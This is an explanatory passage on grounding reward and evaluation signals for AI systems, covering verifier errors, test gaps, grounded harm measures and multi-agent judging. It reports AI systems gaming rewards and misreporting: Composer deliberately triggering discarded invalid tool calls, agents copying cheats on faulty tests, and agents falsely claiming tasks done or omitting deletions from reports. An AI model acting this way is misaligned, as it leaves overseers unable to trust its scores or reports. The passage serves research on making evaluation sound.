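Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight works even if the simulator makes mistakes. The simulator does not need to see the conversation, and if it doesn't, the chatbot cannot improve the simulated result by exaggerating a product's qualities. In a test with a smaller chatbot, true utility was 0.12 when the chatbot's own original model was the simulator, 0.18 with a much larger simulator, and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

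This blocks one way of influencing the score, but a chatbot can still steer people towards choices whose results the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that extended warranties usually pay off, a chatbot that sells them will earn good hindsight ratings.

The shopping task hardly tests this, because a table of product features shows whether a television has an 8K screen. No such table exists for advice about leaving a job or a partner, so the simulator would have to forecast the result.

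Preference training can also damage a good simulator. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model whose estimates of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons between descriptions of outcomes moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes the situation could not produce. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points.

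A simulated consequence is a forecast, so it grounds a score only as far as someone has checked such forecasts against real outcomes. A developer could do this by following up a random sample of users and comparing the simulator's probabilities with what happened to those users.

### Rewards from a checker

Reliability is easier to ground when a program can check the work. In training with verifiable rewards, a checker compares each answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies accepted errors, which are wrong answers that pass the check.

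The reward can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose the checker accepts 60 per cent of answers before training and 80 per cent after it, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Answers that are both accepted and correct then fall from 54 to 48 per cent of all answers.

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reveal whether a checker has accepted wrong answers. A checker can give the same rewards whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong, and training then proceeds in the same way and leaves the same kind of record. Adding a KL penalty does not remove this limit.

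The missing information has to come from outside, for example from people who audit some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues use the auditors' labels to adjust training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. A developer who happens to read some answers and notices a trick also adds outside information, so the proof does not mean that accepted errors always stay hidden.

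#### What a checker leaves out

A checker can test only what its designers thought to include. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) points out that running a program reveals its behaviour only on the paths the tests follow. If every test of a payment program makes a purchase, the results don't show whether refunds work.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured a gap of this kind. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, because the code was badly written, broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

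The maintainers' verdicts were noisy too. Maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of human-written changes that their projects had adopted, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the agents' benchmark scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates. Human contributors would normally revise their work after feedback, but the agents, which date from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to do so.

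Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen when the tests were written for one particular change.

A checker that tests only the end state can also miss dishonesty along the way. In EnvOpt, the agent that falsely claimed to have delivered the clips later got permission and delivered them properly. It received full reward, as did another agent that had admitted the same failure. Training on this reward would give a model no reason to report failures truthfully.

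Developers can look for some of these gaps before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it large numbers of unusual answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. Developers can also practise on tasks that have an exact checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model on deliberately weakened checkers while an exact one scored every output. With one of the weakened checkers, the model lost some true reward in every repeated run. Developers can measure the damage this way only on tasks where correctness is already easy to define.

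### From a vague score to a grounded one

Suppose an agent deletes another team's file to free shared storage, and an LLM judge reads the agent's final report and rates the harm from 0 to 10. The agent can get a low score by not mentioning the deletion.

Orzechowski and colleagues' method suggests a better measure. They fix the condition, the deadline and the independent observer before the agent starts, and allow a verdict of "not determined" when the evidence is missing. Applied to lost files, this might give:

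| | Vague score | Grounded measure |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Harm" | The agent changes or deletes a file outside its assigned folder, and the owner asks for it back |
| Evidence | The agent's report | Fingerprints of file contents before and after the task, and requests to restore files |
| Time window | None | 30 days after the task |
| Who records it | The developer's LLM judge | The storage operator, on a system the agent cannot access |
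| If evidence is missing | The judge guesses | "Not determined" |

Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks. The operator records the event in 20 of them and finds no event in 930. The fingerprints are missing for the other 50. The rate of recorded harm is at least 2 per cent, and would be 7 per cent if all 50 undetermined tasks were harmful. The company should publish both figures. If it left out the 50 tasks, an agent could improve its score by making the fingerprinting fail whenever it damaged something.

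The company also needs a rule for files that the agent damaged but nobody asked to get back. It could contact the owners of a random sample of these files, because some may not have noticed the loss. The measure would still miss an agent that emailed a confidential file to a stranger, since the file would not change. Preventing that needs a separate measure with its own evidence.

### Limits of grounding

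#### Slow and rare outcomes

A 30-day window delays every result by a month. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on real users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, up to 144 newer versions could appear before the first 30-day result arrived.

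Measuring rare harms takes many observations. To be 95 per cent confident that an event happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks in which it never happens. Rare successes are also hard to train on. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) replays a simulated business up to a chosen day and compares four ways of continuing from there. If each has a 2 per cent chance of success, all four fail 92 per cent of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives the model nothing to learn from.

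Developers can use an early sign in place of a slow outcome, but the early sign is again a proxy, so they need to keep comparing it with the outcome, at least for a sample of cases.

#### Harms nobody records

Complaints and restoration requests reflect only the harm that someone notices and reports. Suppose people report 40 per cent of the harm a system causes. If the system becomes more reassuring and people report only 20 per cent, recorded harm halves even though actual harm is unchanged. Evaluators can estimate the unreported harm by examining a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

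#### Evidence the system can affect

Agents can alter their own scoring, but a system can also affect real outcomes through ordinary behaviour. Composer's reward came from real users. In a live comparison, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. During training, however, the model also found two ways to avoid bad scores.

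Cursor had been discarding training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures did not count. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor began counting the invalid requests as failures and changed the reward to stop the decline in editing.

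Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to notice with real users than in a simulated test. That helps when users quickly see that the work is bad, but an edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for years and would count as a success.

#### Choosing which outcomes count

Evidence can show that an event happened, but people still have to decide whether it counts as harm and how serious it is. Under the file measure, losing an old draft counts the same as losing a payroll record. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the problem of how to choose requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions.

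Liang and colleagues' true utility also contains such a choice. A chatbot that persuades every customer to buy nothing scores 0. One that finds 40 per cent of customers a suitable product at the best price, and sells the rest something unsuitable, scores 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. A customer replacing a working television might agree with that ranking, but one whose refrigerator has just broken might prefer to take the risk with the second chatbot.

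## Multi-agent checks

Even with good evidence, somebody has to judge what it shows, and many replies have no outside evidence. Developers can use several models as judges instead of one. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Four designs

A reward-model ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose three models score a correct answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a flattering but useless one 6, 1 and 1. The flattering answer wins if the scores are averaged, by 2.67 to 2.0, but loses if the minimum is used, by 1 to 1.9, because it exploited only one model. If it had exploited all three, neither rule would help. Taking the minimum also means that one faulty model can give a good reply a low combined score.

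A jury consists of several LLM judges, whose majority vote or median score becomes the verdict.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or another model decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018. The judge doesn't need to master the whole subject. If one model cites a court ruling and the other points out that a higher court reversed it, the judge only has to look up the reversal. But if neither model knows about the reversal, neither will mention it. A judge may also favour the more persuasive side.

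Peer prediction is for questions with no answer key. It scores a judge's answer by how well it predicts another judge's answer. Simply rewarding agreement would fail, because judges who called every reply harmless would always agree. One version therefore subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach on different replies:

score = P(agree on the same reply) − P(agree on different replies)

Judges who always say "harmless" now score 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose one reply in ten is harmful, and two honest judges are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. They agree on 82 per cent of shared replies and about 70 per cent of different ones, so they score about 0.12. They could score higher by ignoring harm. If half the replies contain a bulleted list and both judges flag exactly those, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

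### Why independence matters

Suppose three judges each get 10 per cent of replies wrong, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10 to 2.8 per cent. If the judges always err together, it stays at 10 per cent. If they share one common judgement in half of cases and judge independently in the rest, it is

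0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064

A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, then

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the half-shared example φ is 0.5, so three judges are worth 1.5.

Even independent judges give less protection during training than these figures suggest. If each of three judges wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad replies, and their errors are independent, all three approve one bad reply in 1,000. A developer who samples 1,000 bad replies therefore has a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one that all three approve, and that reply then receives a favourable score.

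In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that combining several reward models in an ensemble reduced over-optimisation. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Reward models built on separately pretrained language models worked better together than ones that differed only in their fine-tuning, but they still shared some errors, which training could exploit.

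### What nine judges are worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the overlap for nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on four tests of 1,000 questions each. In three of the tests, the models judge how short statements relate to each other or which explanation fits a story, and the correct answer is the majority verdict of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they choose the better of two replies.

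| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Predicted majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 judges

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The other tests gave similar results, from 2.0 to 2.5.

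Unanimous verdicts were also less trustworthy than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 per cent. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the pair with the most similar errors was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. All but one of the more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the actual and predicted results. The exception was unstable, doing better on RewardBench but worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

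Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions on which people also disagreed. But on 179 questions where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. The tests are multiple-choice and the models are no longer current, so the number could differ for long replies or newer judges. A developer needs labelled examples to identify the best single judge, but can also use them to calculate φ before paying for nine verdicts.

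### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may share errors with the model it is judging, especially if they are the same model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the team calculated

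bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's self-preference bias is 2 places. Comparing ranks for the same answer avoids counting a model as biased just because it writes well. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In 200 simulated consultations, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

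A model may rank its own answers highly without favouritism, because a model that has learned a wrong drug dose may both write it and approve it. Poor judging could also contribute. A model that wrote the worst answers and ranked at random would place its own answers 4.5th on average, far higher than good judges would.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for that kind of confusion by reproducing four earlier studies of self-preference. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout had favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.3 per cent. The probability was only 6.5 percentage points lower for other models' wrong answers. Across the studies, the judges' uncertainty explained about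 90 per cent of the measured self-preference.

A judge may approve a wrong answer because it favors its own output or because it fails to detect the error. The error gets through in either case, so both explanations matter for a reliable check.

Labels that say who produced a piece of work can bias LLM judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that writing style could not reveal who had made a selection. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. When a selection was labelled "your own", judges scored it 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than when it was labelled as another language model's. The effect was the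 same whether the label was true or false.

Developers should therefore hide authorship, but Ansari and colleagues found self-preference even when authorship was hidden, and revealing it slightly reduced the bias. The bias can also extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which examined judges that process images as well as text, found positive bias in nine of 12 pairings between models based on Qwen. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference persisted when judges used detailed marking criteria and was stronger when they recognised their own output.

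### Three jurors from one model

Some juries use one model in several roles. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, describes open-source software that puts an AI agent through a 25-turn conversation full of pressure and tricks. Three jurors, which the prompts make rigorous, lenient and contrarian, then read the whole transcript. They score qualities such as safety and resistance to manipulation from 0 to 10, and cite the turns that support each score. If their scores differ too much, they read one another's reasoning and vote again. The median becomes the result, with a confidence of

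1 − (highest score − lowest score) / 10

Suppose the jurors give scores of 4, 8 and 9. The median is 8 and the confidence is 0.5. If the first juror reads the others' reasoning and changes its score to 8, confidence rises to 0.9, although nobody has found new evidence. The rise would be justified if the others had pointed out something in the transcript that the first juror had missed, but misleading if the juror had simply deferred to them.

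The tests compared two versions of the software, one running on a large model and one on Gemma 4B, a small model. Both versions scored agents that did four kinds of work and ran on two underlying models. The overall scores differed by no more than 0.4 points in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the large version gave a customer-support agent 6.6, while the small version, which was too lenient on subtle failures, gave it 9.0.

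This shows that a cheap jury often gives similar scores to an expensive one. The comparison did not include human verdicts, so it does not show that either is right. It also did not compare three jurors with one, so the benefit of using a jury is unknown. Bousetouane works for the company that develops the software.

The citations are more promising than the personas because they let a person check a finding without trusting any juror. In one example, a medical agent said it had escalated a case and logged a note, but the transcript contained no matching tool calls.

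### When nobody checks the whole

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which gives each agent a chance to notice another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

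Single agents put more weight on catching cases than teams do. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

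Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. That fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not randomly assign these behaviours and the LLM that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

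Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to check the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. This brought teams close to single-agent results, except for Opus 4.6 on the news task, where a gap of 8 points remained. The lead restored testing and fixing, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious. The experiments covered only Claude models.

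#### One agent per user

Those agents worked towards shared goals. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user, and the users shared a resource such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. The paper compared these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. In the budget test, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

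More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients in time and rebooked the people they displaced in 81 per cent of cases without direct messages, compared with 70 per cent with them. Agents without direct messages could still share information through patients' notes and the calendar.

Another test involved group orders and bookings in which one user had a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the order. But that agent often finished before reading its messages, so it had seen the request in time only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

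Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with several remedies. With Opus 5, 47 per cent of the orders succeeded when only a lead agent could check out, but 46 per cent succeeded in a plain rerun with no remedy. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded. Without the plain rerun, a developer might have credited the lead agent with an improvement that was mostly chance.

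In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from any caller raised success with Opus 5 from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent. Separate agents are therefore not always worse, but scores for how well each agent serves its own user could miss the damage to the group.

### How one agent's shortcut spreads

Agents that can see one another's work can also learn to cheat from it. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass it. In teams using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 94 per cent of agents broke the rule after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

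In those teams the cheats arose naturally, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Experiments that controlled what agents saw are better evidence that exposure itself matters:

| Model | No accepted cheat shown | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result may not hold for other Claude models or settings. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), most open-weight models that saw a teammate's cheats rarely adopted them, possibly because some could not carry them out.

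A reviewer that catches cheating does not necessarily stop it from spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, which is almost perfect by the usual measure. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the shared record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. They could still see code there that passed the faulty test. Developers could keep rejected code out of the shared record, or at least explain what was wrong with it.

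Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the record labelled a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after one warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It could persist within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Every task involved programming with one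 faulty test, so other kinds of rule-breaking may spread differently.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer can also check a model against its own answers. Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers across repeated samples or different wordings of a question. This needs few human labels, but it can reward a model for answers that are consistently wrong.

Training a model on the majority vote of its own samples can strengthen a fault that most of the samples share. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 70 per cent of its samples. The majority of five samples then agrees with the mistake 84 per cent of the time, so training on the majority answer would strengthen the fault. If the rate were 30 per cent, the majority would agree with the mistake only 16 per cent of the time, and training would weaken the fault.

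Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave open-weight models one of four faults on purpose, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Most runs reduced two of the faults, but most made sycophancy worse:

| Fault | Runs that reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Relying on misleading cues | 50% |
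| Sycophancy | 25% |

One method makes a model's internal activity similar for two versions of a prompt. It reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but increased sycophancy by 19, probably because the sycophantic models gave much the same agreeable reply every time, while the reward-hacking models tried many different ways of gaming the reward.

Choosing among several samples explains only part of this. When the researchers trained models on their own most probable answers, with no comparison or selection, reward hacking still fell, but sycophancy did not rise. The increase in sycophancy averaged 20 points in a base model but was almost zero in versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again after.

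### When a second model adds information

A second model is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose 20 per cent of replies are harmful, and each of two judges misses 10 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. After one judge clears a reply, the chance that it is harmful is 2.7 per cent. A second clearance changes this as follows:

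| Second judge | First judge's misses that it catches | Chance that a reply both clear is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 90% | 0.3% |
| Repeats the first verdict in half of cases | 45% | 1.6% |
| Always repeats the first verdict | 0% | 2.7% |

All three versions of the second judge have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show whether a second judge is worth adding. The developer needs a fresh sample of the first judge's misses, labelled by people or by a test of what actually happened. The developer should also count false alarms. If a flag from either judge blocks a reply, two independent judges block 19 per cent of harmless replies, compared with 10 per cent for one judge.

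A second model is more likely to catch errors the first missed if it can do or see something the first cannot, such as run the finished program or read a tool log. A different developer or a sterner persona is much weaker evidence that it will catch them. Asking the same model again can reduce the effect of random variation in its scores, but it will not expose a mistake the model makes every time.
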